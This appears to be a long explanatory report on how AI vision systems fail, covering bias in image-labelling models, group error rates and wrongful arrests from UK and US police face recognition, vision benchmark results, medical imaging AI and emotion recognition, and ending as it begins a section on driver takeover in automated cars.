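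In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find and describe about 200 million people in the training pictures of the smaller LAION collection. The software labelled about four times as many people White as Black. Black people appeared with crime-related words 51% more often than their share of the collection would predict, Middle Eastern people 206% more often, and White people 22% less often. The racial categories are rough, since even two human annotators often disagreed about them.

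Girrbach and colleagues measured the link between gender bias in training data and gender bias in models. How often a word appeared with pictures of men or women predicted 60% to 70% of the variation in gender bias across the words they tested. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White. Training data is therefore a well-supported explanation for gender bias, but still only a likely one for racial bias. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) extends this kind of audit to a larger collection and to age and emotion.

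The error rates from 2021 to 2023 are for models that are several generations old. They show how such a failure can arise and how to look for it, but they don't estimate how often a current model would make the same mistake.

### Why average accuracy missed the fault

Of the two LAION models that Birhane and colleagues compared, the one that labelled far more Black people as criminals also scored higher on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification (75.4% against 73.9%). ImageNet's thousand labels are mostly objects and animals, so the test barely measures how a model labels people.

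Even if a test included pictures of people, the problem could be hard to see in the average accuracy. If 5% of the test pictures showed Black people and the classifier labeled 1% of those as animals, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points.

Breaking the results down by group solves this only if each group is large enough. If a classifier makes the error on one in 10,000 pictures of Black people, a test with 300 such pictures has a 97% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing the error, the testers would need about 30,000 pictures. An app that labels ten million pictures of Black people would make the error about 1,000 times. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident and co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, told The New York Times that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion glitch will surface.

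### What each remedy costs

Removing the label was the quickest remedy, and it is defensible for a photo app. Mitchell supported the removal "at least for a while" because few people need to find gorillas in their holiday pictures. In the example with three labels, removing "gorilla" would raise "human being" from 27% to 95%. But if "animal" had ranked second, the classifier would have labelled the man "animal" instead. A company can also keep the scoring unchanged and hide the word. Apple may have done this, since a user wrote in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019) that pictures of monkeys appeared under "animals" but not under "monkey".

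A lasting block on the label also prevents outsiders from checking whether the fault is still there. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, speculated in 2023 that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations. Blocking the label is also no use in a system that needs it, such as a camera that counts gorillas in a reserve.

Adding data addresses a more likely cause, but it costs money and can harm the people in the pictures. When Google tried to include more dark-skinned faces in a facial-recognition dataset in 2019, its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students. Birhane's group used pictures of 597 people who had consented and been paid, which is harder to arrange for millions. Developers can instead adjust an existing model. Berg and colleagues trained one to reduce gender bias, and their simplest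 version cut the bias measures by 69% to 80% but made the model up to 25% worse at other tasks. A better version avoided most of that loss. It also roughly halved the rate of crime labels for White and Black faces, but non-human labels rose from 0.2% to 0.8% for both, so a model corrected for one bias needs to be tested again for others.

With a stricter threshold, the system keeps the label but applies it only when the score is very high. Google did this with "gun" after the thermometer case. The system then misses more real guns. If calling a person a gorilla is 1,000 times as bad as failing to label a real gorilla, the app should show the label only when the probability of a gorilla is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. This works only if the probability is accurate, and the teapot example shows that a softmax share may not be accurate. A threshold also leaves the underlying associations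 in place. With a low threshold, CLIP attached "nanny" and "housekeeper" to women in pictures of members of the US Congress, and "prisoner" and "mobster" to men. At a higher threshold, Agarwal and colleagues mostly saw labels such as "lawmaker".

Having people review each label before it appears is impractical for a photo app, because there are too many pictures and users would not want strangers to look through them. Apple says its labelling runs entirely on the user's phone, so its staff would not see the pictures. Asking the user to approve doubtful labels would not help either, because asking a Black man whether his portrait shows a gorilla is already an insult. Reports from users are easy to collect and worth having, and Google Photos had a way to send them by 2018, but users can send them only after the harm is done.

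People can do more before release by testing for the errors that matter most. Years after the Photos case, Google's internal tests showed that a Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals, according to a person who worked there at the time. Google fixed the fault before customers received the feature.

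## Measuring errors by group: police face recognition

A police face search compares a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from a shop's CCTV, with photographs of people whose names the police know. A wrong match can lead to an arrest, which is more serious than the insulting label Google Photos gave Jacky Alciné. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system reports that police forces and other agencies in the UK run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million pictures of people in custody.

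### How a search produces a suspect

The picture of the unknown person is the probe image. A search then takes four steps:

1. The software finds the face in the probe image and converts its features into numbers.
2. It compares these with the numbers for each picture in the database, and gives each pair a similarity score.
3. It ranks the pictures by score and drops those below the threshold. The rest form the candidate list.
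4. A trained operator looks through the list and passes any face that seems to match to an investigating officer, who checks it again.

Each algorithm has its own scale, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that a match is 80% likely. Without a score threshold, the search always returns candidates, just as the classifier in the teapot example always produced a label. If the person in the probe image is not in the database, every candidate is a false match.

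Officially, this is prior approval. The Home Office says the algorithm makes no decisions and investigators must always look for other evidence before they act on a match. If officers follow this rule, the software does not act alone.

### The test of the national algorithm

The best public evidence on how errors differ between groups is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tested the Cognitec algorithm that the Police National Database uses. The testers took pictures of 401 people from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

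In 3,513 searches, the database contained a portrait of the person in the probe image. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right portrait first in 3,510 of them, or 99.91%. In another 3,914 searches, the database had no portrait of the person, as when police look for someone they have never arrested. The 99.91% figure excludes these searches, which may be more common in practice. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) found that only about 2% of Police Scotland's searches in 2023–24 produced a positive match, although poor pictures may explain some of the failures.

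The next table shows how often the algorithm found the right person when that person was present, and how many searches in every 10,000 returned somebody when the right person was absent.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
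| 0.80 | 99.0% | 4 | 400 | 550 | 990 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 240 | 1,860 | 2,370 | 3,850 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 1,160 | 4,370 | 5,100 | 7,160 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the average for all subjects was 270 false positives per 10,000 searches, but the rate ranged from 4 for White subjects to 550 for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 40 for men and 990 for women. An audit that broke the results down by ethnicity alone would have missed that Black women had the highest rate.

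The exact ratios between the groups' error rates are less reliable than the finding that the rates differ. The White rate of 0.04% seems to be based on a single false match in roughly 1,600 searches, so one more false match would have doubled it. But if the groups had equal error rates, chance would produce differences as large as these less than once in a thousand tests.

A match from the software can therefore be much less reliable for one group than for another. Suppose police run 10,000 searches for White suspects and 10,000 for Black suspects at a threshold of 0.8, and 2% of the suspects in each group are in the database. For the White suspects, the software finds 197 of the 200 who are there and wrongly returns somebody in 4 other searches, so about 2% of the searches that return a candidate are false positives. For the Black suspects, it finds 198 of the 200 and wrongly returns somebody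 in 539 other searches, so about 73% of the searches that return a candidate are false positives. An officer who has learned to trust the software from searches for White suspects will trust it far too much in searches for Black suspects.

A false positive harms the person whose custody photograph appears on the list, usually someone of the same ethnicity and sex as the suspect. The laboratory estimated the ethnicity and sex of these people, assuming that the probe images matched the mix of people police arrest. Asian men made up about 7% of the arrests but 27% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list at a threshold of 0.7. Black women made up 1% of the arrests and 9% of the wrong candidates, while white men made up 69% and 29%.

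### What zero errors can prove

At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm produced no false positives in 3,914 searches. The true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent searches is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, which is approximately

r = 3 ÷ n.

For 3,914 searches, r is about 0.08%, or 8 in 10,000. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be about 20 false positives.

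This limit is too low because the searches were not independent. Each subject appeared in about ten of them, and a person who resembles a stranger in one photograph will probably do so in the next. At the 0.8 threshold, the laboratory's standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in its rates, are about twice as large as they would be if the searches were independent. Standard errors double when the number of searches is divided by four, so the test gave about as much information as 1,000 independent searches. If the same is true at 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.3%. For Black women, who made up only 60 of the 401 subjects, it is about 2%. That limit is probably too high, since their measured rate had already fallen to 1.2% at 0.85, but the results don't rule out a smaller gap.

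The test conditions were also easier than those in police work. The faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while many police probe images come from CCTV or doorbell cameras. The real database is about 100 times larger, which gives more chances of finding a lookalike. Its mix of people is also different, probably with far more White men, which could raise their error rate and narrow the gap between groups. The test shows that the algorithm performs differently across groups, but its figures are not estimates of the error rates in real searches.

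### Who pays for a stricter threshold

At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm produced no false positives but missed more people who were in the database. It found 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of White subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. Per 10,000 searches for people who are in the database, that is 210, 870 and 1,310 false negatives respectively. Black men had the most, at 1,700. No threshold in the table makes both error rates equal across all groups.

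A false positive can make an innocent person a suspect, while a false negative may leave a victim's case unsolved. The police choose the match threshold, and they notice missing leads sooner than harm to a wrongly suspected person.

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier review by the laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision within about a month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

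It is unclear how many good leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false positive and only about 7% of the true matches. If the same was true of real searches, most of the lost results were wrong. But blurred pictures also lower the scores of true matches, so the forces may have been right that they were losing useful results. They would have to record what became of each lead to find out.

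The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the *Summary* states that the system finds over 99% of true matches at that threshold. In the laboratory's test, only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower reached that rate, which suggests that the police use a threshold in the range where the groups' error rates differ most.

### The replacement algorithm

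A better algorithm makes the choice of threshold easier. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the planned replacement on the same photographs. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 on Idemia's scale, while the highest score for a wrong face was 3,051. At any threshold between those scores, the algorithm made no errors of either kind for any group.

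Outside that range, differences appeared again but were smaller than with the old algorithm. At a threshold that gave false positives in 2% of searches overall, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.9% for White men. The old algorithm had rates of 9.9% and 0.0% for these groups when its overall rate was 2.7%. At a much stricter threshold, the new algorithm found 98.3% of Asian men but only 90.2% of Black women.

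The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new algorithm as proven to be without bias. That goes further than the evidence, which covers good photographs, a limited range of thresholds and the same 401 people. If poor CCTV pictures lower the scores of true matches to below 3,000, police will again have to choose between missing suspects and accepting more false positives. Forces can start using the algorithm in 2027, and its safety will depend partly on whether they avoid lowering the threshold when they have few leads.

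### From a match to an arrest

Face recognition has contributed to more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (June 2026). The true number is probably higher, because a suspect may never learn that police used the software. One of those arrested was Richard Dillon, whom police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, suspected in 2023 of trying to lure a child out of a fast-food restaurant. Dillon said he had been over 300 miles away, but police treated the face match as evidence against his alibi. He later cleared his name and is suing the police. Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, spent months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota after police there relied on a face match.

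In another case from the Jacksonville area, the software seems to have correctly identified the man in the photographs. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* describes the case of Nick, an assistant manager at a supermarket. In May 2025 somebody used a dating app to send sexual messages to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. The sender included two photographs of Nick copied from the internet. A face search led the police to Nick, and they arrested him six days after the conversation ended.

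The court documents show no other investigative work before the arrest, although the sender's profile picture showed a different man. A judge signed the warrant and prosecutors took up the case. Nick spent a night in jail, had to live apart from his children and lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees before prosecutors dropped the charges. A perfect algorithm would not have protected him, because the police wrongly assumed that the man in the pictures had sent them.

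By November 2025, British police had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. Several police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said in a statement from their association, the APCC (2025), that the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design". Two months later, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police's software had matched him to CCTV footage from a city he said he had never visited, according to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Police held him for nine hours, says Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance.

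Officers had compared the faces themselves before they arrested Choudhury, but this check failed. Later experiments on overrides help explain why people confirm a machine's errors, but the search itself also makes errors hard to catch. The software picks out the faces in the database that most resemble the suspect's. If one person in a million looks similar enough to fool a careful officer, a database of 19 million different people contains about 19 of them, and the search is designed to find them. An officer who sees a strong resemblance has learned very little, because even a wrong candidate will usually look like the suspect.

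Evidence that does not depend on the face is much more useful. Phone records or a work rota could show whether Choudhury was in Milton Keynes that day, and the same check would rule out most of the 19 lookalikes.

### What the police inspectorate found

In November 2026 HMICFRS, the inspectorate for England and Wales, published the results of its inspection of these searches. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls the searches a valuable tool when police use them appropriately, but finds that safeguards vary from force to force. Some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to confirm a potential match through further enquiries. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the report as saying that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the software, "which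 led to inappropriate investigative action".

Training is part of the problem. The Home Office surveyed 779 users of the national database, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. Only 13% of eligible users responded, so these shares are rough. Respondents may also have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues, in which case the true shares would be higher.

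Checks after searches were also weak. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. Of the 43 forces, two audited the correct number and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not open the database, and the other 22 submitted incomplete figures or none. Inspectors also found that custody pictures that forces should have deleted could still be searched, so some people were at risk of a false match only because of poor record-keeping.

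The inspectorate could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. This offers little reassurance, because forces often lacked the information to judge how well they were using the searches. They also could not clearly show that the searches had improved their performance, so poor records weaken the police's case for the technology.

### The case for the police

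That case is stronger for live face recognition, in which cameras scan people in a public place and alert officers to anyone on a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police used it to arrest 962 people in the year to September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. A six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 more arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, but it might have fallen without the cameras.

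Live systems also seem to raise few false alarms. The Metropolitan Police reported one false alert in almost half a million scans in Croydon, although the force had not released its full evaluation, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Essex Police reported one false match in 383,000 scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Dividing by everyone who walks past a camera makes any error rate look tiny, because hardly any of them are on the watchlist. But one false alert is also a small number compared with 173 arrests. We cannot tell from a single error whether some groups suffer more false alerts than others.

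A live alert is easier to check than a match from old footage, because an officer can question the person on the spot. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* states that the officer must form reasonable grounds for an arrest after the alert. But Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says police detained him for 30 minutes after a false alert while he proved his identity. He took the Metropolitan Police to court, and the High Court ruled for the force in April 2026.

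The data protection regulator's audit of the same force supports the view that searches of old footage need more attention. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that all three of the audit's urgent recommendations concerned such searches.

These searches take seconds, can identify missing or dead people, and reduce the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media. But in the year to March 2025, the software accounted for 2,126 of the 10,431 identifications the Metropolitan Police made from pictures of unknown suspects. People made the other 80%. Mike Neville, a former detective who set up the force's unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces, asks why the money goes into technology instead of staff. His figures are not enough to answer that question, because they leave out how long each identification took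 and how many were wrong.

### Independent evidence before an arrest

The most important safeguard is a rule that police need independent evidence before they arrest anyone. In the UK, the Home Office tells investigators to treat a match as intelligence and to seek corroboration. Under the terms of use for the Florida database that Jacksonville's officers rely on, a match is not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The arrests of Choudhury and Nick show that such a rule achieves little if nobody enforces it. A judge and a prosecutor both handled Nick's case, and either could have asked what other evidence there was.

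Detroit's police accepted a more precise rule in 2024, when they settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested after a face search. They may not arrest anyone based only on a match, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. A witness may well pick a lookalike out of a line-up for the same reason that the software selected him. EU law requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches, but the same resemblance can mislead them too. British searches already pass through an operator and an investigator.

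On 4 November 2026 the UK government announced a law on police face recognition, which it plans to include in a Police Reform Bill. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. If a police force broke the rules, a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology. The government would write a binding code of practice with the watchdog's advice. Police could use face recognition only when they believed wanted people might be in the area, a condition that fits live cameras better than searches of old footage.

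Testing for bias would help only if it covered the threshold that police use and the kind of pictures they search with. The announcement also contains no explicit requirement for independent evidence before an arrest. The code of practice could add one and require officers to record that evidence before making the arrest, so that a supervisor can refuse the arrest and an auditor can later check whether the match was right.

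## Testing other non-verbal tasks: everyday vision, medical images and emotion

A police face search does one job, so a laboratory can measure its errors at each threshold. General models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can be asked any question about any picture, and their error rate depends heavily on the question. In autumn 2026, two teams tested how well GPT-6 Astra counts things in pictures. It scored 82.7 out of 100 in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), where people scored 94.0, but only 27.5 in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

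The scores differ mainly because the teams chose their questions differently. Rasheed and colleagues used existing tests. Su and colleagues collected questions that three people had each answered correctly, such as how many eggs three trays can hold, and then removed those that were easy for models. Their result shows which counting tasks are still hard, but a warehouse couldn't use it to estimate how often the model will miscount boxes.

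The 27.5 is also generous in one respect, because the model got credit if any of three attempts was right. A system that acts alone has one attempt, and nobody is there to pick the best of three. Across all 2,876 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6% on this rule. If its chance of success on each attempt were p, the same for every question, its chance of at least one success in three independent attempts would be

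1 − (1 − p)³,

which comes to about 65.6% when p is 30%. If the model instead gave the same answer every time, its accuracy on a single attempt would also be 65.6%. The true figure lies somewhere between the two.

### Where general models match people

Rasheed and colleagues tested six general models on 34 visual abilities. The table shows some of GPT-6 Astra's scores out of 100, next to published human scores on the same tests.

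| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Reasoning about driving scenes | 80.8 | 88.1 |
| Recognising what a picture shows | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

The last row is the most important for anyone generalising from a good score, such as a hospital that might trust GPT-6 Astra with biopsies because it did well on other medical images. The model scored 86.0 on questions about medical images that mostly test knowledge and reasoning. The pathology test required it to outline cell nuclei on microscope slides and name their types. It could often find the nuclei but struggled to tell the types apart. Even a specialist program scored only 57.1 on this test.

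The model can also add details that were not in the original image. When Rasheed and colleagues asked the model, working with an image generator, to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, the new version showed five pins instead of four and changed the lettering on a banner. That may not matter in a holiday picture, but a similar change to a scan could add or remove a tumour.

### Where they fall far behind

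In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 522 questions about pictures and videos, excluding any that a close-up of the right spot would answer. One question asks whether a diver in a picture can see a black fish. GPT-6 Astra answered that there was a clear line of sight, but the diver is swimming away from the fish. Another question asks whether the letter T would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down from a Wal-Mart shopfront. The model answered yes because the two line up in the picture, but the T is not actually above the sign.

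GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, the highest of 25 models, while people scored 93.1%. The human score is higher because reviewers dropped questions on which people disagreed. Only 15% of the questions that annotators wrote remained in the test. A deployed system also receives ambiguous pictures, which people find harder too.

More thinking did not reliably help. Guo and colleagues used a language model to classify 8,573 wrong answers, and only 5% came from faulty reasoning about facts the tested model had read correctly. In 53%, the tested model had misread something visible, such as an object's size or the direction a person was facing, and in 41% it had missed something the scene implied. Software that let models crop and zoom raised their scores, but they still mistook overlaps in the picture for real alignments almost as often as before.

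These results are also a reason not to use a second AI system as the checker. On questions that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. A second model may therefore approve a mistake that a person would have noticed.

The lowest scores come from ActiveVision, a test that Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Its tasks require the viewer to look at the picture repeatedly. In one example, the viewer must follow a rope through a tangle and list the labelled points it passes. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 items (10.6%). Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. When models had to trace a path, they usually lost it within the first two steps.

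When asked which parts of two panels differed, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference at its three highest effort settings and raised no false alarms. A factory using it to compare each new part with a reference photograph would see no alerts and might conclude that production was going well.

The 10.6% is probably out of date, because ActiveVision dates from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6, and there seems to be no published score for a newer model. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, models look for assembly errors by comparing photographs of IKEA furniture with the instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% in September, up from 28% for the leading model of November 2025, according to IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*. OpenAI's own figure for image understanding rose from 47.4% for GPT-6 to 71.7% for GPT-6.2, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now*.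 The reporter tried both models on holiday pictures and noticed little difference in how well they identified places. For example, both said that a rock arch in Biarritz, France, was in Portugal.

The high and low scores are compatible because established tests contain many tasks that models now do well, while newer ones concentrate on tasks that people find easy and models do poorly. An organisation can't learn from either kind of test whether a model can, for example, check that a fire exit is clear.

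### Answering without looking at the picture

A model can also answer correctly without using the picture. When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures and videos from their test, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, so most of its correct answers had depended on them.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems that anyone can download on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. A typical question asks whether an X-ray shows a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs. One language model received only the words of the question and scored 55.3%, a higher score than two systems that also received the X-ray. It scored 91.8% on a set of questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered yes.

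To find out which systems used the X-ray, the team kept each question the same and swapped in another patient's picture. If the new patient also has the finding, a correct answer should stay the same, and if the new patient doesn't, it should change. The team's measure is

share of correct answers that change when the finding differs − share that change when the finding is the same.

A perfect reader would score 100, and a system that ignores the picture would score 0. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model, changed 53.5% of its correct answers when the finding differed and 23.9% when it was the same, so it scored 53.5 − 23.9 = 29.6. In nearly half the cases where its answer should have changed, it repeated its old answer for the new patient. LLaVA-Med-7B, another medical model, answered yes to every question and scored 0.

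The team also replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B usually declined to answer, as a referral system should. But whenever it or two other models did answer a question about a finding, the answer was no. If such a model were used to clear normal X-rays, it would classify the cat photograph as a normal X-ray.

Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The systems were downloadable models, mostly general-purpose or built for research, so GPT-6 Astra and approved medical software may not have the same fault. But the results show that a buyer can't use an accuracy figure to rule the fault out.

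### A test for one job

Together, these studies suggest how an organisation could test a system before letting it act alone:

1. Collect pictures from the place where the system will work, including the unclear ones, and add enough examples of the rare hazard to measure how often the system misses it.
2. Have people establish the right answers, from later events where possible, and record how well the staff who now do the job perform on the same pictures.
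3. Give the system one attempt at each picture, and count false positives and false negatives separately for each group of people or type of scene.
4. Repeat the test without the pictures, and again with swapped pictures. If the answers barely change, the system is guessing from the question.
5. Compare the system's confidence when it is right with its confidence when it is wrong.

The last step determines whether referral can work. On a test of recognising specific objects, places and people, Gemini 3 Pro gave a confidence of at least 95% for more than 85% of its answers, as The Decoder reported in *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*. It was right 47.4% of the time, so at most 56% of those confident answers could have been correct. With a threshold of 95%, it would have referred fewer than 15% of cases and made many mistakes alone. Gemini 3 Pro is an older model, but the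 check takes little effort and applies equally to new ones.

### Breast screening and normal chest X-rays

The most serious proposals for software to read images alone are in medicine, and breast screening has the best evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

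Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. False positive rates were similar, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without, and the number of readings fell by 44%. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better check on missed cancers is the number that appear between screening rounds, after a clear result. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. The difference may be due to chance, and the results don't rule out a rate up to 18% higher with AI. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading, but weaker evidence that it was better.

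*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites a British trial in which AI replaced the second reader. Performance was equivalent, and humans did 46% less reading. The paper points out that a radiologist remained accountable throughout both this trial and MASAI, so neither supports fully autonomous reading. In MASAI, the only thing the software did alone was decide whether a second radiologist would read the images.

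In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist if its confidence is high enough. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a tool of this kind on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients in Denmark. It recognised 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while radiologists had recognised 72.3% in their original reports.

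But 72% of these patients had an abnormal X-ray, and the tool cleared only 130 people. Ten of them had something abnormal, so about 8% of its all-clears were wrong. That share would be much lower in a healthier population. If 100 of 1,000 people had an abnormal X-ray and the tool's error rates stayed the same, it would clear about 252 of the 900 people with normal X-rays and one of the 100 with abnormal ones, so about 0.4% of its all-clears would be wrong. A hospital therefore needs to know how often the all-clears are wrong among its own patients.

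### Dividing the cases

The cardiologist Eric Topol and the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar argued in 2025 that doctors and AI systems should often work separately instead of both examining every scan. In one version of their proposal, software reports the clearly normal cases and radiologists read the rest. Rechecking every result saves a doctor little time and risks automation bias. Waiting for a radiologist also harms patients. Beger and colleagues cite a 30% shortfall of radiologists in the UK, where a scan that software could clear today may otherwise have to wait.

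One objection is that this only works if the software can tell which cases are easy. Lotfinia and colleagues found that models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the part of the X-ray showing the finding than in correct answers that didn't. Nobody looks again at a cleared scan, so a missed tumour may stay hidden until the patient falls ill. Regular checks could catch such failures, but Beger and colleagues report that most radiology departments lack the staff and infrastructure to keep evaluating the systems they already use.

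Dividing the cases also changes the radiologist's job. The scans left to radiologists are rarer, harder or more ambiguous, and trainees learn what normal looks like from routine scans, which they now see less often. Beger, who works for the equipment maker GE HealthCare, expects there to be fewer radiologists, each with a harder job. Korchi, a radiologist, expects demand for imaging to grow enough to expand the profession.

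The case for dividing scans between software and radiologists is strongest where a hospital has measured the error rate among scans the software cleared and sends a random sample of those scans to radiologists who don't know the software's result.

### Reading feelings from faces

A later biopsy can show whether a radiologist or a program was right about a tumour. Software that infers emotion from faces rarely has such a check. Its makers usually train and test it on pictures that people have labelled "angry" or "sad", or on actors' poses. A high score then means that the software's answers match the labels. Guo and colleagues therefore treat results on their own questions about emotion and intent as agreement with annotators, not as the truth about the people shown.

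Most of this software relies on the theory that each basic emotion has a characteristic expression, such as a scowl for anger. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the evidence by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists, found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that they often do something else, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. A 2021 meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of about 0.3 between the strength of a reported emotion and its expected expression, where 1 would be a perfect match.

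However, there is evidence that facial expressions are not random. Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) analysed six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. But the study linked expressions to situations, such as weddings or sporting events, and did not record what anyone in the videos felt.

Even software that recognised every facial expression would often misjudge emotions, because expressions are only weakly linked to feelings. Suppose that an employer's camera flags every scowl as anger, and that staff are angry in 50 of 1,000 moments. If they scowl in 30% of those moments and 5% of the other 950, the camera will flag 15 angry scowls and about 48 others. It will miss 70% of the angry moments, and about three-quarters of its flags will be wrong.

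Software might judge emotion better if it also used voice, posture and context. To show this, its makers would have to compare its output with what the same people said they felt at the time, and such reports are imperfect. The EU has banned most emotion recognition at work, but an employer elsewhere could still mark down a call-centre worker for looking annoyed, and she would have no practical way to prove that she was only concentrating.

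Some uses of the same cameras avoid the problem because what they detect is easier to verify. A car can monitor whether the driver's eyes are closed or turned away from the road, and testers can check both against a recording.

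## Cars that rely on a driver to take over

Many cars that steer themselves still depend on the driver to prevent a crash, so some carmakers monitor drivers' eyes. How much a car depends on its driver varies with its level of automation. SAE International (2022), a standards body for vehicle engineers, distinguishes six levels.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot cope |
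|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or helps for a moment | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | System | System |

The driver of a Level 2 car must supervise it and spot problems herself, even if her feet are off the pedals. In a Level 3 car, she can watch a film but may have to take over the driving. A Level 4 car needs a safe fallback because no one can be relied on to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name.

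### What happens in a takeover

When a car asks for help, the takeover has five steps:

1. The system meets a limit, such as missing lane markings or a stationary vehicle in its lane.
2. It alerts the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration.
3. The driver looks up from whatever she was doing.
4. She works out what is happening and decides whether to brake or steer.
5. She puts her hands and feet on the controls and acts.

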